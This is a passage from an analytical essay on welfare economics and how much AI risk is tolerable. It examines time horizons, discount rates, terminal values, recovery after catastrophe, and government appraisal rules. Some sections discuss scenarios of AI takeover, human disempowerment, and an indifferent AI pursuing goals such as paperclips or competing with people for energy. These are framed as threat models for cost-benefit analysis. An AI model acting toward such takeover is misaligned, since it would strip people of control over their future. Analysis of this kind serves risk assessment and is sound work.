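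### Changing each input tenfold

Suppose a policy cuts the extinction risk from AI by one percentage point. Suppose also that a civilization that survives AI has 10 billion people, that each year of life is as good as one today, and that, with a constant hazard from other causes, the civilization lasts an expected 10,000 years. The policy's benefit is then 0.01 × 10,000 × 10 billion, or a trillion years of life.

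The table shows what happens to this benefit when one input changes and the others stay the same, in billions of years of life (own calculations):

| Change | Every year counts | Only the next 1,000 years count | 1% pure time preference, no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95 | 9.9 |
| Civilization lasts 100,000 years | 10,000 | 99.5 | 10 |
| Civilization lasts 1,000 years | 100 | 63 | 9.1 |
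| Ten times as many people | 10,000 | 952 | 99 |
| Each year of life is ten times as good | 10,000 | 952 | 99 |
| Only a tenth of the risk reduction lasts | 100 | 9.5 | 1 |

When a model counts every future year in full, all four inputs are equally important. A finite horizon or a positive discount rate removes most of the effect of a longer future, but it does not limit the effect of a larger population or better lives if these arrive immediately. A planner who counts only the next 1,000 years therefore still has to make assumptions about population and quality of life. The same horizon would exclude any extra people who appear only after thousands of years of space settlement.

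The future outweighs the present even in the more cautious columns. If the 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 years left, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves them an expected 3.2 billion years of life. In the unchanged case, the same cut is worth 30 times as much over a millennium and three times as much with a 1% pure time preference (own calculations).

A tenfold change is also modest for some of these inputs. Population estimates range over 28 orders of magnitude, from Earth to a supercluster of digital minds, but in Jones's model with γ = 2 the value of a year of life can rise by only a sixth. An author who wants a very high or very low continuation value can most easily get it by changing the assumed population.

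### Should a tiny chance of a vast future decide?

The largest estimates strongly affect the expected value because nobody can rule them out. If humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of a future in space worth 10^34 years of life, and otherwise has 10^18 years of life on Earth, the expected total is about 10^28 years, almost all of it from the unlikely future in space.

Tarsney reaches the same result when he allows for uncertainty. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of nullifying events no higher than one in a million years. These two possibilities are enough to make preventing extinction 47 times as good as the health programme. If he also allows a one-in-a-million chance that each settled star supports 10^25 digital minds, the ratio rises to at least 158 billion. One reviewer suggested that the probability of such minds,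 or of settlement at 80% of the speed of light, might be as low as 10^-1000, which would remove their influence. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits the choice is partly subjective.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes settle a decision. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a simple rule of this kind fails when many small contributions add up. On Tarsney's numbers, a $1 million grant has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. If everyone ignored chances that small, humanity would turn down 500 billion such grants, even though together they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point (own calculation).

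That argument justifies acting on a small chance of making a difference, but not relying on a small chance that the future is vast. Many grants together can make survival much more likely, but the value of every grant depends on whether settling space is physically possible, so funding more of them doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Relying on a tiny chance of a vast future also gives unstable advice about AI. Suppose AI raised the chance of settling space from one in a million to two in a million. A planner who maximizes expected value would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% in exchange, because the expected value of the future would double. If AI left the chance unchanged and brought only wealth, the same planner would refuse an extinction risk of one in a trillion (own calculations). No evidence could distinguish between those two chances of settling space, so the decision to adopt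 AI should not depend on them.

Tarsney proposes testing how much a decision depends on small probabilities by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how much probability must be removed before the ranking changes. In his example, the case for preventing extinction could depend on probabilities of 10^-18 or less under cautious assumptions, but on 10^-8 or more under optimistic ones. His own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities probably still requires them to prioritize preventing extinction, though he considers this borderline.

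In Jones's model with γ = 2 and no discounting, the prospect of 714 years of survival on Earth is enough reason to reject an instant singularity that carries a 1% risk of extinction. A planner could ignore every possibility less likely than one in a million, including settlement of other galaxies, and still reject it. Vast estimates of the future's value change the advice only for much smaller risks, or when AI itself affects the chance of reaching a vast future. Tarsney similarly suggests that it may make sense to care about the next thousands or millions of years without giving much weight to the billions or trillions after them.

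## What remains after a catastrophe

The cutoff 1 − W₀/W₁ assumes that a failed AI leaves nothing of value behind. But a failure could leave survivors who rebuild, people living under machine control, or AI systems with lives of their own. A planner who considers these possibilities has to decide what each is worth.

### The cutoff when something is left

As before, W₁ is the value of the future if AI succeeds and W₀ is its value without AI. Let W_c be the value of the future after a catastrophe. Adopting an AI that has a probability δ of causing one is then worth

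(1 − δ) · W₁ + δ · W_c

The planner is indifferent when this equals W₀. Solving for δ gives

δ* = (W₁ − W₀)/(W₁ − W_c)

The numerator is the value that success adds to a future without AI, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. When W_c is zero, the ratio reduces to the familiar formula.

For the singularity in Jones's model, with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, the future without AI is worth about 93% as much as the future with it. The tolerable risk then depends on W_c as follows (own calculations):

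| Value after a catastrophe, as a share of success | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| 93% | 100% |
| 86% | 50% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 0 | 7% |
| −100% (as bad as success is good) | 3.5% |
| −1,000% | 0.6% |

If a catastrophe would leave people as well off as they would have been without AI, the planner has nothing to lose and accepts any risk.

When failure could take several forms, W_c is their average value, weighted by probability. If half of all failures would leave 50% of the value of success and the other half would be as bad as success is good, the average is −25% and the cutoff is 5.6%. Averaging the two cutoffs in the table instead would give 8.75%, which is too high (own calculations).

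### When survivors can rebuild

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that extinction would be about a million times worse, counting the people who would never live.

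How much worse it is depends on whether the survivors' descendants make up the numbers. Jones's planner, who treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, is right only if the population never recovers. Suppose instead that the population would have been constant, and that after a disaster it grows by 1% a year until it regains its old size. The table shows the expected loss, where 100 means as much life as the whole population lives in a century (own calculations, without discounting):

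| Event | H = 100 years | H = 1,000 years | H = 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% die, no regrowth | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% die, regrowth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% chance that everyone dies | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% die, regrowth | 98 | 362 | 362 |
| Everyone dies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If survivors can rebuild the population, a 10% chance of extinction is 19 times as bad as the certain death of 10% of people when losses are counted over a century, and 187 times as bad when they are counted over a millennium. The population recovers from a 10% loss in about 11 years, so later years add nothing to the damage, while the loss from extinction grows with every year counted.

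Recovery from a war that kills 99% of people takes about 460 years. Over a century, that war is therefore almost as bad as one that kills everyone, and most people are right that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit's view that the difference between the two wars is greater is right only if the horizon is longer than about 720 years. Extinction would be a million times worse than the 99% war only if humanity would have lasted about 360 million years without either war (own calculations).

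Public opinion is consistent with a short time horizon. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that they generally did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. More people agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad after thinking about the long-term consequences, or when the question was about an animal species instead of humans. Shulman and Thornley cite this survey.

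Some philosophers would reject Parfit's ranking at any time horizon. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that, other things being equal, a world in which a couple has a third child is exactly as good as one in which they don't. If the same is true of whole generations, a world without future people is no worse for lacking them. A war that kills everyone is then worse than one that kills 99% only because it also kills the last 1% of today's population. That difference is one ninety-ninth of the difference between peace and the 99% war.

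For a planner who does count future people, the possibility of recovery changes how the horizon affects how much AI risk is tolerable. If failure kills 99% of people but leaves the survivors' consumption on its old path, the tolerable risk over a century is 6.3%, compared with 6.2% for extinction, assuming an instant singularity, γ = 2 and no discounting. Over a millennium, it is 2.0%, compared with 0.7% for extinction. With no end date, the planner would still accept a 2.0% risk of this disaster but no risk of extinction (own calculations).

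That conclusion holds only if the survivors are almost certain to recover. A 1% chance that they die out instead would account for about 97% of the expected loss over a million years (own calculation). Recovery could also be harder after an AI disaster than after a war. Growiec and Prettner describe a world that depends on an AI which one day stops working. By then, people can neither understand its technology nor maintain its factories, and they may have to start again from a primitive level amid violent conflict. Whether humanity would survive depends on the state of the world when the AI fails.

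### Losses that last

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck assume that a catastrophe permanently lowers consumption by some fraction. Growth then resumes at its old rate from the lower level, and further catastrophes can follow. If consumption halves and then grows by 2% a year, people regain their old living standard after 35 years, but they always have half of what they would otherwise have had.

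With bounded utility, such a loss matters less as consumption grows. At γ = 2, halving consumption doubles the gap between people's utility and its upper bound, but growth shrinks that gap towards zero. If AI brought either an instant singularity or a permanent halving of consumption, the planner would accept a 50% risk of the halving at every horizon, because the gain and the loss shrink at the same rate (own calculation).

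Martin and Pindyck also show that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on what other catastrophes would leave behind. In one example, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent a disaster that halves future consumption, but 40% if a second disaster were going to halve it again, because poorer people need their remaining consumption more. The effect is the opposite for extinction, because other extinction risks shorten the future and so make preventing any one of them less valuable.

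#### Counting the dead

In a later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck add catastrophes that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged, as the flu pandemic of 1918–1919 roughly did. They estimate that it would be worth giving up more than 10% of consumption forever to prevent future pandemics.

In a draft of *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) also model a population that never catches up. In their milder case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people. After 1,000 years, the expected population would be 45% of what it would have been without pandemics (own calculation). If survivors replaced the dead within a few years, there would be almost no shortfall.

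Their utility function lacks the constant that makes life better than death in Jones's model, so they cannot assign death a utility of zero. Instead, they calculate the cut in consumption that would be as bad as dying, which is 88% at γ = 2. This calculation uses a value of a statistical life that they put at seven times lifetime consumption.

This method has a surprising implication if applied to extinction, which they don't attempt. Set today's consumption at 1. A living person's flow utility is −1/c, a dead person's is −8/c, where c is what they would have consumed, and a singularity raises utility to zero. Let A be the sum of 1/c over all the years that count. Then W₁ is 0, W₀ is −A and W_c is −8A, so the cutoff is

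δ* = A/8A = 12.5%

The answer is the same for a century, a millennium or an endless future (own derivation). But in Jones's model, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 6.2% over a century to 0.7% over a millennium.

The two models differ because Martin and Pindyck keep the value of a life at a fixed multiple of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less utility, so losing a life reduces utility by less. Losing a year of life reduces utility by 7 units today but by only 0.95 a century from now. In Jones's model, the loss rises from 6 units to 6.9 (own calculations).

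The evidence on incomes favours the fixed multiple. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%. In their model it rises by 1%, and in Jones's, at γ = 2, by about 2.2% (own calculation). But Martin and Pindyck justify giving the dead a utility that depends on consumption partly on the grounds that other people inherit their wealth. After an extinction there would be no heirs, so their method is a poor guide to that case.

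#### Technologies that people cannot abandon

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that only part of the economy escapes a disaster. Each sector can adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, sectors that can switch back return to the old technology, which has kept improving. The others must keep using the new one forever, and the damage grows with its capabilities.

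In their numerical example, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and each of these suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output. A locked-in sector's net contribution is therefore zero or negative. Suppose the whole economy adopts the technology at once, which raises its growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and a disaster happens immediately or never. At their discount rate of 4%, the future is worth 71 years of today's output without a disaster, −46 with one, and 50 if the economy keeps the old technology. Adoption is then worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 18%, compared with 30% if a disaster simply reduced output to zero (own calculations).

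The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can adopt the technology gradually and learn from each year without a disaster. Starting from a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, the best plan reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years, because faster growth also makes the irreversible damage grow faster.

This result depends on how long the lock-in lasts. At 3.8% growth, 82% of the discounted damage in the locked-in sectors falls more than a century after the disaster. If people ended the lock-in after 50 years, 90% of the total discounted damage in those sectors would disappear (own calculations). Assuming that the lock-in is permanent is reasonable for an AI that nobody can switch off, but harder to defend for one of the paper's examples, students who learn less because schools have come to rely on chatbots.

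### Living under AI control

If AI systems took control and people lived on without any say in their future, the simplest approach would be to score that future as zero, as Growiec and Prettner do by counting permanent disempowerment as doom. The consumption-based models imply something quite different. In Jones's model, people who keep today's consumption forever have a flow utility of 6 out of a possible 7, whoever is in charge. The table shows the tolerable risk of a takeover under different assumptions about life afterwards, for the singularity with γ = 2 and no discounting (own calculations):

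| Life after a takeover | Flow utility | H = 100 years | H = 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption, permanently | 6 | 43% | 5% |
| Half of today's consumption, permanently | 5 | 22% | 2.5% |
| Scored as zero | 0 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| As bad as success is good | −7 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Extending the horizon from a century to a millennium divides the tolerable risk by almost nine in every row. A planner who places a high value on life under AI control therefore tolerates more risk, but still cares about the long-term future.

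One reason to count what remains after an AI takeover as zero is that the takeover might only delay extinction. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, and an AI with other goals would compete with people for energy. If people kept today's living standard for 50 years and then died out, the tolerable risk would be 11% with a time horizon of a century but 0.75% with a horizon of a millennium, which is almost the same as for immediate extinction (own calculations). Zero is also a fair approximation if humanity would otherwise have settled other galaxies, since even a billion good years on Earth would be a tiny part of that future.

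What remains after a catastrophe may still have positive value. Many people today have little influence over how their country is run and still find their lives worth living. Growiec and Prettner's utility function also supports this view. In their preferred case, people who kept only a hundredth of today's consumption would still have 95% of the maximum flow utility (own calculation). A planner who calls that future doom must therefore value something other than consumption. Growiec and Prettner mention other things people value, such as agency, purpose and social ties, but their formula gives no weight to any of them.

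Surviving a catastrophe could be worse than extinction if people lived in misery with no way to end it. An AI that is indifferent to humans would have little reason to keep them alive, so this danger comes more from an AI that cares about people in a distorted way. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose idea of human consumption includes something harmful, such as a new addictive drug. They assume that the AI eventually kills everyone, but a version that kept its users alive could be worse.

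The consumption-based models are a poor guide to how bad life would have to be before it was worse than death. With γ = 2, Jones's flow utility reaches zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year (own calculation). Billions of people live on less than that now, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. Jones fitted the function to what Americans pay for safety, and it shouldn't be used to decide which lives are worth living.

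During the Cold War, people had a similar debate over whether it was "better to be red than dead", meaning to live under Soviet rule than to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow to settle the case against nuclear deterrence, chiefly because it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations. The same objection applies to comparing AI control with extinction, but counting later generations doesn't always favour survival. They would benefit if life under AI control were tolerable or people could eventually regain their freedom. If AI control were permanent and life under it miserable, each new generation would make the outcome worse.

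A planner who cannot estimate the value of disempowerment should at least keep its probability separate from that of extinction. If the two are equally likely and disempowered people would keep today's level of consumption, the tolerable combined risk is 11% over a century. If both outcomes are valued at zero, it is 6.2% (own calculations).

### If AI systems have welfare

An AI that replaced humanity might leave behind a civilization of machines. Growiec and Prettner give such a civilization no value because they count only human welfare. In their simplest case of a takeover by an AI that doesn't care about people, the AI maximizes the same kind of utility function as a human planner, but with a product such as paperclips in place of human consumption. The AI could achieve this goal without anyone enjoying the result. They stress that an AI doesn't need to be conscious to take over. A world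 of capable machines could therefore contain no welfare, and this possibility is the strongest reason for giving it no value.

A person-affecting planner also holds that machines that don't exist yet cannot make up for the deaths of existing people, however happy those machines would be.

A planner who adds up all welfare would struggle to justify excluding AI systems that have experiences. In Bostrom's largest estimates of what humanity could achieve, almost all the minds are digital. A planner who counts such minds as humanity's descendants needs a reason to ignore them if they replace humanity. Their origin might matter if human relationships or traditions have value in themselves, but a formula that only adds up welfare omits that value.

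Suppose there is a probability q that the successors have welfare, and that in that case their civilization is worth a fraction a of success. Then W_c is q · a · W₁, and if the future without AI is worth 93% of success, the cutoff is

δ* = 0.07/(1 − q · a)

With q at 20% and a at 50%, the tolerable risk rises only from 7% to 7.8%. But if the planner assumes a successor civilization would be worth 100 times as much as success, a 1% chance that it has welfare is enough to justify certain human extinction (own calculations). The planner can reach this conclusion by counting huge numbers of digital minds after a takeover but leaving them out of the successful future. To be consistent, the planner would have to count them in all three futures.

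The value could also be negative. An AI might create vast numbers of other AI systems to work for it, and it might not care whether they suffered. If the successors' lives are equally likely to have the same value as success or the negative of that value, their expected value is zero and the cutoff is again 7%. Investigating AI welfare would still be useful. At a 5% risk of a takeover, the planner would adopt the AI, but should reject it if the successors were certain to suffer, because the cutoff would then be 3.5%. Finding out whether they would suffer before making the decision would raise the expected value of the future from 95% to 96.5% of the value of success (own calculation).

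## Why models stop counting where they do

For an AI that brings only wealth, extending an undiscounted horizon from a century to a millennium cuts the tolerable risk from 6.2% to 0.7%, so a modeller needs a good reason for where the horizon ends. Some reasons are principled and would still apply if the modeller could calculate and predict everything. For example, on a person-affecting view the horizon depends on how long people alive today will live, and in Tarsney's model distant benefits count for less because later events may cancel them. Other reasons are practical, and better mathematics, computers or forecasts would remove them.

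### Simple algebra

Constant growth, a constant hazard and an infinite horizon make these models easy to solve. If flow utility u and the effective discount rate r never change, the future is worth u/r today and will be worth u/r to the survivors in 50 years, so the planner faces the same problem at every date and has to solve it only once. With an end date H, the survivors' future in year t is worth u · A(r, H − t), which falls to zero as t approaches H, so the best decision can change every year.

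For a one-off choice, an infinite horizon saves little work. A finite horizon only requires replacing 1/r with A(r, H), and the formula for the risk cutoff stays short. An infinite horizon saves more work when people make a new decision every year, such as how much to save or spend on safety.

Constant growth is the more problematic assumption. At 2% a year, consumption would be about 485 million times today's level after a thousand years. With bounded utility, that absurd figure doesn't visibly distort the results, but it does mean that people without AI eventually catch up with people who have it.

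Suppose instead that ordinary growth stops after 50 years, when consumption is 2.7 times today's level. For an instant singularity with γ = 2 and no discounting, the tolerable risk changes as follows (own calculations):

| Growth without AI | H = 100 years | H = 1,000 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year forever | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 2% a year for 50 years, then none | 7.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

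In the second row, the horizon hardly matters, and a 1% risk is worth taking at any horizon. The horizon's strong effect in the first row therefore depends on a forecast of growth over many centuries, which nobody can make with any confidence.

Assuming a constant hazard can mislead in the opposite direction. If the extinction hazard from other causes stays at 1% a year, the tolerable risk for the singularity is 4.8%. If the hazard is 1% a year for 50 years and then falls to 0.01%, the tolerable risk is 0.09% (own calculations, with no pure time preference). A modeller with perfect data from those first 50 years could not tell the two cases apart.

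An infinite horizon simplifies the algebra, but there is also a principled argument for it. If people matter equally whenever they live, there is no moral reason to stop counting at a particular date. That argument supports counting all future years, but not assuming that growth and danger stay constant.

### Models that have to end somewhere

A computer can solve for only a finite number of dates, so economists who built numerical planning models in the 1960s had to decide what to do about the years after the last date. Ignoring those years gives strange results.

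In an economy where capital earns 5% a year and provides all income, people with log utility and a pure time preference of 3% should save 40% of their income forever if there is no end date. The economy then grows by 2% a year. If n years remain and nothing has value afterwards, they should consume a fraction 1/A(0.03, n) of their capital each year. They save 37% of income when 100 years remain and 23% when 50 remain. About 30 years before the end, they stop saving and start to consume the capital itself (own calculations).

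Safety spending collapses too, as Jones's formula for the best level of spending shows. Suppose that the risk this year is 0.1% after people have paid for safety, that spending 10% more would cut it by 1%, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With no discounting, the best share of income to spend on safety is (own calculations, ignoring later dangers):

| Years left in the model | No terminal value | Terminal value of 100 years of life | Terminal value of 1,000 years of life |
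|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7% | 10.7% | 39.8% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 8.3% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6.2% | 37.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.7% | 37.5% |

In the first column, people spend less and less on safety only because the model is approaching its end date. Adding a terminal value prevents spending from collapsing, but that value then determines most of the result.

#### The standard repairs

One fix is to calculate the terminal value from a steady state, in which the economy grows at a constant rate. In the saving example, the right terminal value for a capital stock K is (log K)/0.03 plus a constant. If the modeller adds this at the end date, people save 40% of their income every year, as they would with no end date (own derivation).

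Another fix is to set a terminal condition on capital. For example, the modeller might require enough investment in the last year for capital to keep growing by 2%. Since income is 5% of the capital stock, people must then save 40% of their income that year. With conditions like this, the first part of a finite plan can approximate the first part of an infinite one, and in some restricted cases match it exactly.

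Early work focused mostly on making such models solvable. *A Dynamic Nonlinear Planning Model for Korea* (Kendrick and Taylor, 1968) describes a group of models, including one by Barr and Manne (1967), that used straight lines to approximate curved functions. Kendrick and Taylor used the curves directly in their own experiments.

Large models often save computing time by jumping several years at once. Mercenier and Michel (1994) found in *Discrete-Time Finite Horizon Approximation of Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems with Steady-State Invariance* that a common way of doing this could distort the steady state by making it depend on the lengths of the jumps.

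A simple version of the problem arises when a modeller compounds the discount rate over each jump but adds up investment without compounding. At a pure time preference of 3%, capital in a steady state without growth should earn 3%. The model instead settles where capital earns 3.4% with ten-year jumps and 6.8% with 50-year jumps (own calculations). A terminal value based on that steady state would be wrong too. Mercenier and Michel worked out the conditions a model must meet to avoid the problem, and meeting them greatly improved the accuracy of its results.

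Steady-state repairs also require the modeller to know the economy's final growth rate. That is awkward if growth depends on decisions within the model, such as how much people invest in research. *Approximating Infinite-Horizon Models in a Complementarity Format* (Lau, Pahlke and Rutherford, 2002) removes this requirement. It describes an economy through paired conditions. For example, people invest in a project only if its return covers its cost. The model can then solve for the final capital stock without a growth rate specified in advance.

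Debts raise a similar difficulty in models with several countries or groups of people, since some may still owe money to others at the end date. Lau and colleagues also solve for the change in these debts, which lets them approximate the infinite-horizon result with only a few time periods.

The simplest fix is to move the end date so far away that it barely affects the early years. With 200 years left, people in the saving example save 39.9% of their income, almost the same as with no end date (own calculation). Villemot's (2012) slides *Dealing with nonlinearities* describe a similar approximation for economic simulations, which assumes that the economy returns to equilibrium by a finite date instead of approaching it forever.

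A distant end date isn't guaranteed to solve the problem, though. Grinold's *Approximation of Optimal Solutions for Infinite Horizon Linear Programs* gives a procedure that works for almost any linear planning problem whose best value is finite, and shows that other procedures do not work in general. This restriction matters for AI models because some of the futures they compare have infinite value.

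#### Why the repairs don't work for extinction

Decisions about saving depend on how much an extra unit of capital would be worth at the end date, not on how much it is worth to be alive then. In the saving example, adding a constant to the terminal value, whether 200 units or a million, leaves the best saving rate at 40%. Economists who study saving can therefore ignore this constant, and they often leave it out of the utility function as well.

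With Jones's value of life and a discount rate of 3%, that constant includes 6/0.03, or 200 units, for being alive at all. Extinction eliminates these units along with everything else. A terminal value that works perfectly for deciding how much to save could therefore be useless for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

A terminal condition on capital is no better, because it can force people to leave factories behind but gives them no reason to ensure that anyone survives to use them. Moving the end date further away also fails if there is no discounting. In the example above, the best level of safety spending rises from 5.7% of income with 100 years left to 37.5% with 1,000 years and 86% with 10,000 years, and it levels off only as it approaches the whole of income (own calculations).

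Discounting would make safety spending settle much sooner, but the discount rate would then determine how much survival is worth. A steady state cannot supply the missing value either. Models of saving can estimate one from the economy's present behaviour, but that behaviour is little guide to how many people will be alive in a thousand years or how good their lives will be. Choosing a last date makes a model easier to compute, but setting the terminal value in an extinction model requires ethical and empirical judgement that no numerical method can replace.

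### Official horizons

Governments also need to decide how far into the future to count costs and benefits. Their rules are a natural precedent for models of AI catastrophe, but those rules reflect the kinds of decisions governments usually make.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells British officials to count costs and benefits over 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and ten for regulations and nearly everything else. The horizon should cover a proposal's whole lifetime, including the cost of winding it down. For proposals with important effects beyond 60 years, such as vaccination and nuclear waste storage, officials agree a longer period with the Treasury. A measure to prevent human extinction would presumably qualify for a longer period.

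HM Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and the University of York reports that the government has promised to review the rate every five years. According to HM Treasury's summary of the earlier rules, written for its review, the discount rate on money was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% until year 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, the Treasury had also limited present-value calculations to 125 years.

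*Forthcoming change*, a government notice about transport appraisal, explains that any appraisal running beyond 50 years needs an additional calculation without pure time preference. This gives officials some protection against relying too heavily on one discount rate, but it doesn't test how the choice of end date affects the result.

The old 3.5% rate also included 1% for catastrophic risk, along with 0.5% for pure time preference and 2% for growth in consumption, according to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). If the whole 1% were annual extinction risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century (own calculation). An analyst who used this rate and then added a separate risk of extinction from AI might count some of the same risk twice.

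Circular A-4, a document from the White House budget office, contains the US rules for analysing regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, then reinstated it in February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the presidential order behind the reversal and mentions a legal objection to it.

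The 2003 circular asks agencies to cover a period long enough to include all of a rule's important effects, without fixing a number of years. Its two standard discount rates, 3% and 7%, act much like a cut-off. At 7%, 99.9% of the value of an endless, constant stream of benefits falls within the first century. The 2023 version had a standard rate of 2%, and its rates for the distant future fell gradually to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At a constant 1.1%, a third of the value would fall after the first century (own calculations).

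#### The climate precedent

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases use a much longer horizon, counting harm up to 2300. This date is also largely a convenience, because the population and income projections behind the estimates end then.

A rough calculation shows how much the end date matters. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes damage that stays at a constant share of world income forever. The damage then grows with the economy, so the share of its discounted total that falls after 2300 depends on how far the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. That share is 0.4% if the difference is two percentage points, 6% if it is one point, and 25% if it is half a point (own calculations). Stopping in 2300 therefore makes little difference at high discount rates but could leave out a substantial part of the damage at low ones.

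The table applies the official horizons to AI. The second column shows how much of an endless constant stream each horizon leaves out at the Treasury's old rates on money, and the third shows the same for welfare discounted at 0.1% a year. The last column gives the tolerable risk for an instant singularity with γ = 2 and no discounting (own calculations):

| Horizon | Left out at old UK money rates | Left out at 0.1% a year | Tolerable AI risk |
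|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (UK regulations) | 73% | 99% | 12.9% |
| 30 years (UK refurbishment) | 40% | 97% | 10.7% |
| 60 years (UK infrastructure) | 18% | 94% | 8.3% |
| 125 years (old UK limit) | 4% | 88% | 5.2% |
| To 2300 (US climate damage) | 0.1% | 76% | 2.6% |

At ordinary government discount rates, a model that stops at one of the longer horizons leaves out very little of the future's present value. If a modeller uses the same horizon with a much lower discount rate, the model leaves out most of that value.

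Even the climate horizon of 2300 would be misleading for AI. Without discounting, a model that stopped then would include 99.6% of the benefit of a singularity, because people without AI would have nearly caught up, but only 27% of the years of life lost to extinction over the next millennium (own calculations).

A short horizon is reasonable for regulations because a government can review a regulation after ten years and change it if circumstances have changed, so today's officials don't have to plan for the whole future. This reasoning applies only to reversible decisions, and gives no reason to ignore what happens after an irreversible outcome such as extinction.

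If extinction happens in year 9, a ten-year appraisal can count each death at the full value of a statistical life, which includes years that person would have lived after the horizon. This way of valuing deaths makes the cut-off less severe but also more arbitrary, because the same appraisal counts nothing if extinction happens in year 11. In both cases, it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

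### Not knowing the distant future

Nobody can predict what the world will be like in several centuries, and this is perhaps the most natural defence of a short horizon. But such uncertainty is a reason to consider a wide range of values for later years. Truncation instead sets the value of every later year to exactly zero, which in an extinction model means that the survivors' lives are no better than everyone being dead.

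A planner could reasonably assign zero value to the years after a model stops counting if they expected good and bad futures to balance exactly, but not merely because they don't know what those years will be like. Suppose the planner trusts the singularity model with γ = 2 for a century and has no idea what follows. Not knowing whether AI's later effects would be good or bad, the planner might assume that AI makes no difference on average to survivors' lives after year 100. But those lives would still have some value, and extinction would prevent them.

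Over the first century, the singularity adds 43.2 units of welfare per person. If the survivors' lives are worth 7 units a year for another 900 years, the tolerable risk is 43.2/7,000, or 0.6%. If those later years are worth only a tenth as much, it is 3.3%. A planner who doesn't know which is right should therefore report a range from 0.6% to 3.3%. Stopping after a century gives 6.2%, which is above that range (own calculations). The planner's ignorance about AI's distant effects is a reason for more caution than the truncated model implies.

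Governments already have a way to represent uncertainty without an end date, which is to use discount rates that decline over time. Freeman and Groom explain in an essay on appraisal that these rates decline because future interest rates or growth are uncertain, not because growth is forecast to fall. If the right discount rate for money is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a pound in 100 years is worth either 37p or less than 1p today, and 19p on average. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5p (own calculations). Averaging uncertain hazards leads to the same kind of underestimate.

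Averaging the values gives distant years more weight when the planner knows less about them. But Freeman and Groom warn that this applies to uncertainty about interest rates and growth. Pure time preference shouldn't decline with distance without an additional reason.

When a model uses wide ranges, a few unlikely but enormous futures can dominate the average. Ending the sum after a century is a poor way to prevent this, because it leaves out all later value even though humanity could plausibly survive into the next century.

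### A test for any model

A reader can check whether a model's recommendation depends on its time horizon by doubling the horizon and, in a separate calculation, halving the terminal value. The reader should compare the recommendations rather than the totals, since a total can double without changing the choice. The modeler should therefore specify the decision first, such as whether to accept a 5% risk of extinction.

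For a constant stream of welfare, doubling the horizon multiplies the total by 1 + e^(−rH). With a horizon of 100 years, the total rises by 14% at a discount rate of 2% and doubles without discounting. A model with no end date has no horizon to double, but the reader can still treat everything after year 100 as a terminal value and halve it.

The table shows what happens to the tolerable risk in several of the cases discussed so far, all with an instant singularity and γ = 2 except where stated (own calculations; the infinite-horizon starting figures are the published ones):

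| Case | Original | Horizon doubled | Value after year 100 halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, 100 years | 6.2% | 3.5% | Nothing to halve |
| No discounting, 1,000 years | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 2% discount rate, no end date | 7.1% | No end date | 7.6% |
| Growiec and Prettner's preferred case (30% growth, γ = 1.5), no end date | 0.28% | No end date | 0.28% |
| Mortality halved, Jones's low discount rates, 100 years | 26% | 39% | Nothing to halve |
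| The same, no end date | 91% | No end date | 88% |

An AI with a 5% risk passes in the first row but fails when the horizon is doubled. A 1% risk passes both times, and a 10% risk fails both times. The model can therefore be robust for one decision and unreliable for another.

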